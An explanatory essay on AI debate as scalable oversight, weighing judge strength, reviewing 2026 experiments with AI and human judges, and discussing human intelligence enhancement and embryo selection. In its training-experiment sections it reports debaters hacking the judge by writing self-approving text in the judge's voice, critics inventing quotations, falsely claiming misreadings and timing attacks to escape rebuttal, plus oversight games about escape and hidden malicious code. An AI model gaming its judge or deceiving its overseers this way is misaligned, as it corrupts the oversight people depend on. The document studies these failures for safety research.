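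Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has to check an AI system's multiplication of two large matrices (tables of numbers). The person could redo the multiplication, but in the example they get it right only 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product, above the target of 5%. They could instead run five quick tests, each of which multiplies both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. Each test catches a wrong product at least half the time if the person carries it out correctly, and five of them reduce the risk to 3.3%. If the load of the full multiplication were half as large, its risk would fall to 3.4%, and the person wouldn't need the quick tests. The example shows how an expert might need only one large check where other people need several small ones, though the loads in it were chosen for illustration, not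 measured.

Accuracy matters even more in debates that developers have to repeat. In the earlier example with a sensitivity limit of 4, the 2026 protocol takes about 4,700 runs, and one loss is enough to reject the claim. A judge who is wrong about 1% of steps would make about 47 mistakes in those runs and so reject nearly every true claim. With an error rate of 0.1%, the judge would still make about five.

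Developers could count a claim's losses instead of rejecting it after the first one. In the worst case, though, a false claim loses only about one more run in every 1,000 than a true claim. By a rough calculation, detecting this difference would take about 250,000 runs with a judge who is right 99% of the time, and about 33,000 with one who is right 99.9%. Developers would also have to know the judge's error rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

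Asking several people and taking the majority answer, which Chen, Kalai and Xi mention, can raise accuracy without a more intelligent judge. If three judges are each right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99.97% of the time, and a true 30-step argument has a 99% chance of passing. Three ordinary judges would then do better than one judge who is right 99.9% of the time.

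The calculation fails if the judges share a misconception. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes random noise in people's answers, which enough samples can overcome, from systematic error, which needs separate treatment. An enhanced judge might have an advantage that a panel can't match, because that judge might not share the misconception.

Even so, a judge's accuracy depends on which steps it is judging. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to concentrate an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge who is right about 99.9% of ordinary steps could be right far less often about the steps that a trained debater puts forward. A more intelligent judge would have fewer blind spots, but training would push the debaters towards those that remained.

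### What the debaters have to supply

In the million-step argument, it takes twenty binary digits to identify the false step, one for each two-way choice that narrows the argument down to a single step. An honest debater who knew those digits could lead the judge straight to the error, and a single check would settle the debate. If the debater doesn't know them, the bound requires about 839,000 checks for a verdict that is right 90% of the time.

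*Debate is efficient with your time* greatly generalizes this point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest total number of bits a judge must read from the input and transcript to reach the right answer every time. The definition assumes that the honest debater plays perfectly, and it sets no limit on the transcript's length. For essentially all the problems the 2018 theorem covers, this number grows only logarithmically with the input's length, so it is around 20 for an input of a million bits.

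The proof applies the earlier protocol, in which one debater writes out a computation and the other names a faulty operation, to the judge's own computation of a verdict. Even if that computation would be very long, the judge only has to read a short address and check one logical operation on two bits.

A better judge could improve only a little on this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the answer can depend on any bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) of the input's n bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read, and accepting a wrong verdict up to a third of the time, would save at most about three bits. The judge may not need to read many more bits than this minimum. Nobody has shown that any problem solvable in polynomial time needs as many as log₂(n) + 6 bits. Such a proof would also show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n logic gates,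 and the best such bound proved for a specific problem is about 5n.

All this assumes debaters with unlimited power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens to the count when the debaters are limited, but the answer is fairly clear at the extremes. If the debaters can find the flaw, an ordinary judge only needs to check a small step correctly. If they have no idea where it is, even a much better judge will usually fail to find it in a very long argument. In either case, making the debaters better at finding errors would help more than making the judge better at checking steps.

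Between the extremes, the judge's ability and the debaters' can combine. Suppose the honest debater can tell which way to go at eight of the twenty forks. That leaves 2¹² = 4,096 steps where the error could be. The ordinary judge with 1,000 checks finds it 24% of the time, while the judge with both improvements from the table can check all 4,096 steps. Each additional fork the debater can work out helps as much as doubling the judge's speed.

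### Concepts that shorten the argument

Barnes and Christiano point out that the argument may change with the judge, whereas the case for the debaters' ability assumes that it stays the same. Experts have more sophisticated concepts than laypeople, which let them make "a much more compact argument" for the same conclusion. A layperson can't follow the compact version, so the expert has to replace each concept with a long explanation.

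The 2020 question about the melting ice cube with an air bubble in it shows the difference. By Archimedes' principle, a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water. The ice melts into that same weight of water, which fills the space the ice took up below the surface. So the water level stays the same, if one ignores the tiny weight of the air. A judge who knows the principle can check this argument in three steps. For a judge who doesn't, the debater might have to derive the upward force from the water's pressure on each part of the ice, and the opponent could dispute every step of the derivation.

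A concept that removes levels from the tree helps the judge far more than extra speed, because each level removed divides the number of checks by ρ. If the concept cuts a conjunctive binary argument from twenty levels to ten, the judge has 1,024 steps to check instead of more than a million. The judge would have to work a thousand times faster to get the same benefit from speed.

The judge also doesn't have to find the error in the dishonest argument. If the honest argument is short enough to check in full, the judge knows the opposite conclusion is false and can ignore the tree that supports it. A judge who understands Fermat's theorem can run the test on RSA-2048, see the number is not prime, and ignore claims about ranges of factors.

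Concepts can make an argument more stable as well as shorter. A judge who knows a field may see that two lines of evidence are independent, and so accept an argument that rests on either of them. Lowering the sensitivity from 4 to 2 in a five-level debate reduces ρ^d from 1,024 to 32. In the 2026 protocol, the judge may also reject a correct breakdown of a claim if the breakdown is too hard to verify. A judge with a better grasp of the subject would need to do this less often.

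A smarter judge could in principle have far fewer steps to check. In the model of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI system's 1,000-step argument might take a million steps when written out for people, while a judge who could follow the system's own steps would have only the 1,000 to check. But that judge would need to understand the system's heuristics about as well as the system does, which is a lot to expect of a somewhat more intelligent person.

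It's also unclear how much intelligence helps a judge acquire the right concepts. Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis is that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and learning patterns from data. Debate mainly checks step-by-step reasoning, so a judge without the experts' experience may have no reason to trust their concepts, however intelligent the judge is. A dishonest debater can also propose an attractive but false principle that makes the wrong answer follow in three steps, so a concept helps only if the judge can tell that it is sound.

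Barnes and Christiano describe two ways the problem can persist when a model's own concepts don't reveal the flaw. Every argument that people could follow may be so long that the model might not be able to find an error in it. Or there may be an argument in which the model would find any error, but it can't convince the judge of this. In the first case, a better judge helps only by being able to follow shorter arguments that people can't. In the second, a more knowledgeable judge could be easier to convince.

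Richer concepts are therefore the strongest mathematical reason to expect a smarter judge to help a lot, and their effect is also the hardest to quantify. A judge's reading speed is easy to measure, but there is no formula for how many levels a better understanding of physics would remove from an argument about icebergs.

### A sense for suspect arguments

An experienced judge may distrust an argument without being able to say what is wrong with it. The bound doesn't account for this either, because it assumes that the checker learns whether a step is true only by checking it. If the judge suspects a particular branch, that suspicion works like a debater's partial knowledge, and each fork the judge gets right halves the remaining search.

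Suspicion of a whole argument, by contrast, can lead to the right verdict without any search. Suppose half of the long arguments that a judge sees are obfuscated, and the judge distrusts 80% of those and 20% of the honest ones. The judge is then right 80% of the time. That is well short of the reliability that training would need, but much better than 1,000 checks can achieve against a million-step argument. A deeper tree doesn't automatically reduce this accuracy, because if the dishonest debater adds four levels, the argument may look just as suspicious as before, or more so.

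But debaters in training can adapt to the judge. If an argument loses whenever it looks suspicious, training will favour obfuscated arguments that look ordinary, and the 80% will fall. Honest debaters will also learn to avoid sound arguments that look odd. A judge's suspicion should be more reliable when the debaters have not trained against that judge or anyone with similar instincts. So a judge who is unusually good at spotting bad arguments may be more useful for auditing finished work than for scoring debates in training. This would fit what Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect, which is that models will do most of the judging and people will audit the results.

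## Experiments with AI judges of different strength

Researchers can approximate the effect of making a judge smarter, which they can't do with a person, by giving the same debates to a stronger AI model. AI verdicts are also cheap to collect. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 of them for the study in which 507 people judged short debates.

### Judging skill and general ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a model's skill at overseeing other models depends on its general ability. As a rough measure of general ability they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The scores follow the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two players matters. If the overseer's score is E₁ and its opponent's is E₂, the overseer should win with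 probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A player who is 400 points behind should therefore win about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had models play four oversight games against each other, and scored each model's skill in each role separately. They expected skill to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum ability, a model can't play the game at all, and slightly more ability doesn't help. Above the minimum, skill rises steadily. Further ability stops helping once the model plays as well as the game allows, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. A simple counting game with a known perfect strategy followed this pattern.

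In the debate game, two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge then picked the winner. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges with greater general ability did better. The debaters' success hardly depended on their ability, perhaps because a stronger model argues both sides better. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth set, of yes-or-no questions, the judge's ability made little difference.

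Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points below the system it oversees. They allowed oversight to proceed in stages, with each model checking a slightly stronger one, wherever that improved the odds. The estimates were:

- 51.7% for debate
- 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor
- 10.0% for spotting malicious code hidden in a program
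- 9.4% for stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulated scenario

Success generally falls further as the capability gap between the judge and the AIs it judges widens. At this gap, a debate judge is barely better than chance, because guessing would be right half the time. That baseline makes debate seem far better than the other methods. A more capable judge would narrow the gap, which should help on most of the question sets.

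### A threshold for AI judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when a weak judge benefits from debate. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution to a problem, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model from the same developer then ruled on whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also ruled after hearing only the proposer defend its solution.

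The table shows how the judge's *balanced accuracy* changed when debate replaced the one-sided defence, as reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026). Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids.

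| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in balanced accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +13.1 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |

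Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only when the judge is above a capability threshold, which depends on the subject. The results from the three code pairings fit this well. The threshold can't be a fixed level of problem-solving ability, because Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points on logic puzzles even though it could solve only one in eight. The results on mathematics problems, which they added later, are harder to interpret. gpt-oss-20B gained 5.8 points on these, although it had gained nothing significant on code. But it judged the mathematics about as well when it read only the proposed solution, without a defence or a critic, so debate had mostly kept it from being misled by a one-sided defence.

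According to Elasky and colleagues, a judge benefits from debate when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. They reviewed a sample of the correct verdicts for signs of checking. The judges that benefited from debate checked in 91% to 100% of cases after a full debate. On code, gpt-oss-20B checked in 82% of cases after a one-sided defence but in only 31% after a debate.

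A stronger judge is more likely to meet one condition, because it is more likely to check what it reads, but less likely to meet the other, because it has less to learn from the critic. On code, gpt-oss-20B was already slightly better than its critic at classifying solutions, so it might not have benefited even if it had checked every claim. Neither condition was met in the code pairings that did not benefit, so the study can't show which one mattered. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because the study had so few pairings.

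Even the judges that benefited from a critic often followed it when it was wrong. Qwen3.5-35B was right 87.5% of the time when its critic was right and 46.6% when its critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to make mistakes on harder problems. The prompt told the judge to check the solution for itself, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of its improvement came from "rubber stamping" a critic that was usually right.

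This would be dangerous in an ordinary debate, where the critic wins by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong. Here the critic could agree with the proposer and had no reason to mislead. A reader objected that the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and left out the adversarial setting that matters for oversight. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both kinds of debate in training.

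In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed a similar threshold for human judges, but they expected debate to make judges below it worse, whereas the weakest judges in the 2026 experiments mostly stayed the same. Irving and Askell also asked whether judging ability carries over from one subject to another, and hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who consistently outperform experts. gpt-oss-20B's mixed results are slight evidence that an AI judge's ability to use a debate may not carry over well.

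### The same debates before people and models

Debate made some judges less accurate in the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. Besides human judges, they tested eight AI judges, all weaker on standard benchmarks than the Claude Opus 4.5 debaters. The table gives accuracy before and after one debate for the human judges and six of the models.

| Judge | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
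| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, went from fairly accurate to no better than chance, as the 2019 proposal would predict for a judge below the threshold. The pattern is less clear above the threshold. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate before the debate, but debate seems to have helped one and hurt the other.

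People had more room to improve than most of the models, so the table doesn't show that they are better judges. About half the people started with a false belief by design, while most of the models already knew the answers. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also instructed the models to hold either a true or a false belief, which brought their starting accuracy down to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. GPT-5.2 barely changed overall, and in its runs with a false belief, accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Unlike a person with a mistaken belief, the model had been instructed to hold it, so this result may reflect how closely the model follows instructions more than how it weighs arguments.

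Groups of human and AI judges also behaved differently. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Debate followed by voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI groups, and groups of seven did no better than groups of three. These AI groups consisted of copies of one model, so they probably shared many mistakes. In groups of seven drawn from different models, discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

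### What happens to a judge during training

Judging finished debates is easier than judging debates during training, because in training the debaters keep adjusting to whatever wins. They can learn to earn reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well, which is called *reward hacking*.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton studied this in August 2026 with a Gemini model and a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that stayed the same throughout training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems. In the simplest version, the larger model wrote solutions and was rewarded when the judge accepted them. Its accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned, among other tricks, to write passages in the judge's voice approving its own solution. About 90% of its solutions contained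 such passages when training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers, without any judge, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

That is only about two percentage points. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall after its peak. In real use, developers would have no answer key, so they couldn't tell when to stop training.

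They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The debaters exploited this judge sooner. When the first debater was allowed to answer the critic, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge without this extra round. The extra round did not improve accuracy with the normal judge. Developers can therefore, to some extent, use a longer debate in place of a better judge.

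The critic also learned to exploit the judge. At first it won almost every debate by writing at great length, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, but these could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the question. When the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, it learned slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy, and a better judge might help with either problem.

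In July 2026, Wells and colleagues, whose work Brown-Cohen and Kenton discuss, compared a weak and a strong judge more directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-30B to debate solutions to school-competition mathematics problems. The weak judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the strong judge was another copy of Qwen3-30B. The critics learned to attack every solution harshly, even correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, they learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in their final statement, when the other side could no longer reply.

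This misled both judges, and they rejected more and more correct solutions. The weak judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps, while the strong judge's declined more slowly and by less. The researchers blamed the rules of the debate, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. A better judge slowed the exploitation but did not remove the critic's incentive to seek rejections. The solutions still became more accurate with both judges. These results come from a single training run per condition, on problems that the strong judge could assess almost perfectly at the start.

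Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further. They hypothesize that strong training against any fixed source of reward will find and exploit its flaws, "no matter how intelligent" it is, unless developers add something to prevent this, and they propose adding debate. If they are right, a more intelligent judge would only delay the exploitation. Their experiments support this for judges weaker than the model in training, since every model they trained on a judge's approval alone learned to exploit that judge. They did not test judges far more capable than the debaters. Delay could also be enough in practice, if training ended before the debaters found the flaws. And a human judge isn't fixed like the judges in these experiments, because a person who notices a new trick can stop falling for it or ask for a change in the rules.

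Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used a substitute for training that takes less compute. Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and looked at which ones a judge preferred. On programming problems, the more strictly they selected for the judge's approval, the less often the selected solutions were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most persuasive criticism made almost no further difference to accuracy. The general pattern was similar with three different judges. The main experiment used only 28 problems, and the researchers expect that some effects of real training would not appear with this method.

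### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play a version of prover-estimator debate, in which one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The questions were about passages several thousand words long. The debaters were small Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The judges at the bottom of the tree of subclaims were much more capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

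Neither debater learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed during training. In one transcript, a subclaim had little to do with the claim it was supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level. The larger models did no better, though the 8-billion-parameter version took four days for 120 rounds of training.

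This is the only training experiment here in which the judge was stronger than the debaters, and the judge could not make up for their weakness. If the debaters cannot break a claim into relevant parts, a correct ruling on the last part is little evidence of whether the claim is true.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and say it is not merely a matter of scale. Their evidence for this is weak, because they also list small models, shallow trees and noisy rewards among the likely causes. They say the results do not refute the protocol. The theorem guarantees that a good estimator exists, and these models were probably too weak to come close to one.

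### No deliberately obfuscated arguments

None of these experiments included deliberately obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou say that they made no test set with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. Elasky and colleagues say that the problem doesn't directly apply to their protocol. They found that a debate ending with the critic's opening statement worked as well as one with rebuttals, so nobody had to follow a dispute through a tree. Carro and colleagues limited each side to 300 words in total. Arcadia Alignment left splitting problems into subclaims for later work.

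Brown-Cohen and Kenton came a little closer by instructing the first debater to give wrong answers. Early in training, it drew conclusions that its own working didn't support, and sometimes it mentioned the instruction. These were ordinary mistakes that a critic could point to. The debater soon learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win.

Of these experiments, the code game run by Engels and colleagues comes closest to testing the search for a hidden flaw. One model altered a working program to give a wrong output on a particular input, and another model checked the program for anything suspicious. Checkers with more general ability were only slightly better at this, which is a little surprising, because one might expect ability to matter most when a checker searches for an error alone. But the programs were short and the flaws were often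 obvious to people, so even weak checkers caught many of them. The attacker also had to supply the input that triggered the flaw, so it could locate the flaw exactly, whereas neither side can do this in an obfuscated argument.

A problem similar to the honest debater's did appear by accident. Arcadia Alignment had turned off the critic's private reasoning to save money, so the critic had to look for errors while writing its criticism. It often announced several flaws, realized they were not flaws, and only then found a real one. The researchers say the judge had good reason to distrust it by then. An honest debater who guesses where an error is could lose credibility in the same way.

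Irving's complaint that follow-up experiments were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" predates these 2026 studies but still applies. A study with 976 programming tasks can detect quite small changes in a judge's accuracy, but adding more tasks won't show how judges cope with obfuscated arguments if the debates don't contain any.

Researchers could build such a test with existing models by giving judges of different strength a mix of long sound arguments and long arguments with one hidden error, after checking that the debaters could not find the error. If stronger judges told the two apart more often, researchers could make the arguments longer and see whether the advantage lasted. The theory in the last section predicts that this advantage would shrink for judges that only check more steps, but might last for those that understand the subject better.

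### Why a gap between models is not a gap in IQ

The step from a weak model to a strong one can't be converted into IQ points, so these results can't be read as a forecast for enhanced judges. IQ measures how a person compares with other people. The average is 100, and someone who scores 115 is ahead of about 84% of the population. Chatbot Arena scores come from votes on which of two answers people prefer, and Engels and colleagues suspect that some of the differences in score reflect how pleasing the answers are, not how intelligent the model is.

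The same gap between two models also matters much more on some tasks than on others. In the estimates above, an overseer at a 400-point disadvantage had a 9.4% to 51.7% chance of success, depending on the game. So even among models, a gap in general ability doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in judging skill.

A "stronger judge" also means something different in each experiment. Elasky and colleagues used different models from the same developer, which may differ in size, training data and training method. Two people with different IQ scores usually have much more in common than two such models. Brown-Cohen and Kenton used one model and weakened it by not letting it reason before answering, which is more like making a person answer immediately than like lowering their intelligence.

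Weak AI judges often fail in ways that a careful person would not, such as summarizing a claim without checking it or accepting a verdict that a debater has written for them. The human judges the OpenAI team selected in 2020 had all passed a test of attention and critical reasoning, and they still struggled with obfuscated arguments. Stronger models may do better partly because they have learned to check claims, which such people already do. If so, we could infer little from the models' improvement about how much greater intelligence would help human judges like these.

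Using AI judges may also make the problem look harder than it is. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the judge and the debaters came from the same developer and had probably learned from much of the same data, so they may share blind spots that a person would not have. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that people overseeing a far more capable system could face different kinds of failure, though they think the experiments may be a fair comparison if developers use each generation of models to judge the next.

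To connect the two scales, researchers would need to give the same debates to models and to people whose ability has been measured. Carro and colleagues gave both groups the same kind of debates, but compared the people by their prior beliefs and confidence, not by how well they reasoned.

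## How much human ability varies, and how much it helps in finding errors

A gap between AI models can't be converted into IQ points, so evidence about enhanced judges has to come from people. How much an intervention would help depends on how many IQ points it could add and how much better each point makes someone at finding errors. Researchers have estimated the first in some detail but have barely measured the second.

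### The case for enhancing people

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. He argues that people need to become more intelligent before they can make advanced AI safe. In a post that the researcher Wei Dai quoted in a discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer expected 30 to 50 years of hard work to be enough, because this civilization "is not able to tell whether or not alignment work is real or bogus".

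Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the argument at more length in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They object to relying on AI systems to do alignment research, as many AI researchers hope to do. A system that could solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers, they argue, would be capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check whether its solution was safe. They say more intelligent people could work on the problem instead, and would come "pre-aligned", with much the same motives as everyone else.

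Yudkowsky and Soares use alchemy as their example of bad judgement. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from only believing you know, but alchemists reliably confused the two. Scientists usually recover from such mistakes because their predictions fail and they can try again. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity forced them to abandon it. AI developers can't rely on this kind of correction if releasing one misaligned system would be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalizing, so that they would still make mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident.

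Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), gives related reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), including deference to Yudkowsky. Another is that if people get only one attempt at building a very powerful AI system, they have to understand the problem in advance, which takes difficult new ideas. Benson-Tilsen also argues that hardly anyone thinks the world would be safer if people were less intelligent, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest.

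These writers want enhanced people to do alignment research. They don't discuss having them judge AI debates, which would be a narrower job and might require less ability.

### Objections to the plan

Enhancement may come too late. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), by Benson-Tilsen, lists ways that enhancement could backfire. One reader wrote in response that enhancement would clearly take much longer than developing superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that there was a substantial chance of having enough time, and that brain implants or signalling molecules might in theory work faster than genetic methods. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that enhanced researchers could not win a race against frontier AI. They think many such people would need years or decades, so governments would have to stop frontier AI development first.

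More intelligent people might also speed up progress in AI capabilities. Benson-Tilsen's list includes the worry that enhancement would most help fields held back by a lack of difficult ideas, and that basic research on more powerful AI is one of them. People can do this research on an ordinary computer, so it is hard to regulate. Alignment research would speed up too, but more powerful AI could still arrive first.

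Wei Dai replied to Yudkowsky that if society can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, policymakers also can't tell that Yudkowsky is right about this. An enhanced judge would face a similar problem, because other people would have to decide whether to trust verdicts they could not check.

The claim most relevant to judging is that greater intelligence would cure overconfidence, and there is little evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data. But Einstein also spent about three decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Benson-Tilsen concedes that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, though he expects this to be harder when they understand the danger concretely.

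### The IQ scale

IQ scores have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points around the average of 100. If they follow a bell curve, the number of people above a given score falls quickly:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 205 | 7 | 1 in 780 billion |

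In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen's goal is to have many people at the level in the last row. Probably none of the roughly eight billion people alive are at that level. A score of 205 is extrapolated from the curve, beyond anyone a test maker could have tested, so it is unclear what such a person could do.

IQ only ranks people, so someone who scores 130 is not 30% more intelligent than average, and the score cannot be converted directly into the number of errors they would find.

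### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the method closest to ordinary medicine. A couple having in vitro fertilization (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with IQ. The clinic then implants the embryo with the highest score.

In a simple model, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

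15 × √(r²/2) × m,

where r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The division by two reflects the fact that the scores of one couple's embryos vary only half as much as those of unrelated people. The last factor, m, is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 IQ points. The estimate assumes that the embryos' genetic potential has a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that the laboratory can measure it accurately. In the formula, this corresponds to a genetic score that explains half of all variation in IQ, but no such score existed. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of embryo selection over 50 years to be significant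 but probably not drastic, unless scientists could also make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a real polygenic score that explained 4.3% of the variation in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random into 500 imaginary couples, simulated each couple's embryos, and picked the embryo with the highest score. The average gain was about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five, the typical number from one IVF cycle.

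Branwen's *Embryo selection* (2016) estimates how much variation a score could explain if it captured the effects of all common genetic variants, and its result falls between these figures and Shulman and Bostrom's. The formula reproduces all of these results fairly well, so the dispute is almost entirely about how much the score can explain.

| Estimate | Variation in IQ explained | Embryos | Average gain |
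| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karavani and colleagues, real score | 4.3% | 5 | 2.5 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, real score | 4.3% | 10 | 3 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, score explaining four times as much | about 17% | 10 | 6 points |
| Branwen, all common variants | 33% | 10 | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied) | 10 | 11.5 points |

Better scores help much more than additional embryos. Karavani and colleagues estimate that even selecting from 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain of selecting from ten.

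Scores have improved since 2019. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, estimates that the expected gain from selecting among ten embryos is at most about 6 points. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), written by advocates, reports that the company Heliospect offered selection worth 3 to 7 points, depending mainly on the number of embryos. The sceptics and the advocates now roughly agree on the size of the gain. Fertility clinics do not offer polygenic screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026).

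These are averages, and a particular child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues worked through a case with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. The chosen child's expected IQ is about 106, but 95% of such children would score between 88 and 125, and about one in four would score below 100. Karavani and colleagues also looked at 28 large families whose children had grown up, using height because they had no IQ data for them. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family's average in five.

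### Larger gains and the time they need

Scientists would need much stronger methods to produce the people Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Benson-Tilsen's overview gives two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, as an optimistic upper limit on the gain from editing genes in adult brains. Many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood, and the edits would miss many cells. Doctors also have no good way to deliver the editing tools throughout the brain, and the tools can damage DNA.

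Benson-Tilsen favours changing the genome before conception or at the start of development. The overview estimates the gain using genetic scores that explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is therefore about 0.35, which Benson-Tilsen rounds down to a third. Raising the score by ten standard deviations would then raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Laboratories might raise the score this much by editing stem cells or by repeatedly selecting among cells in a dish. They don't yet know how to give such a cell the right *epigenetic* state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active, so that it develops into a healthy baby.

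The 50-point estimate could be too high. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, about the 2019 study, explains that these scores predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. Part of their accuracy comes from reflecting ancestry and the home that parents provide, and editing an embryo's DNA changes neither. The estimate also assumes that genetic effects keep adding up in the same way far beyond the range in any population scientists have studied. If the estimate is right, a child who would otherwise have had an average IQ would reach 150, still 55 points short of Benson-Tilsen's goal.

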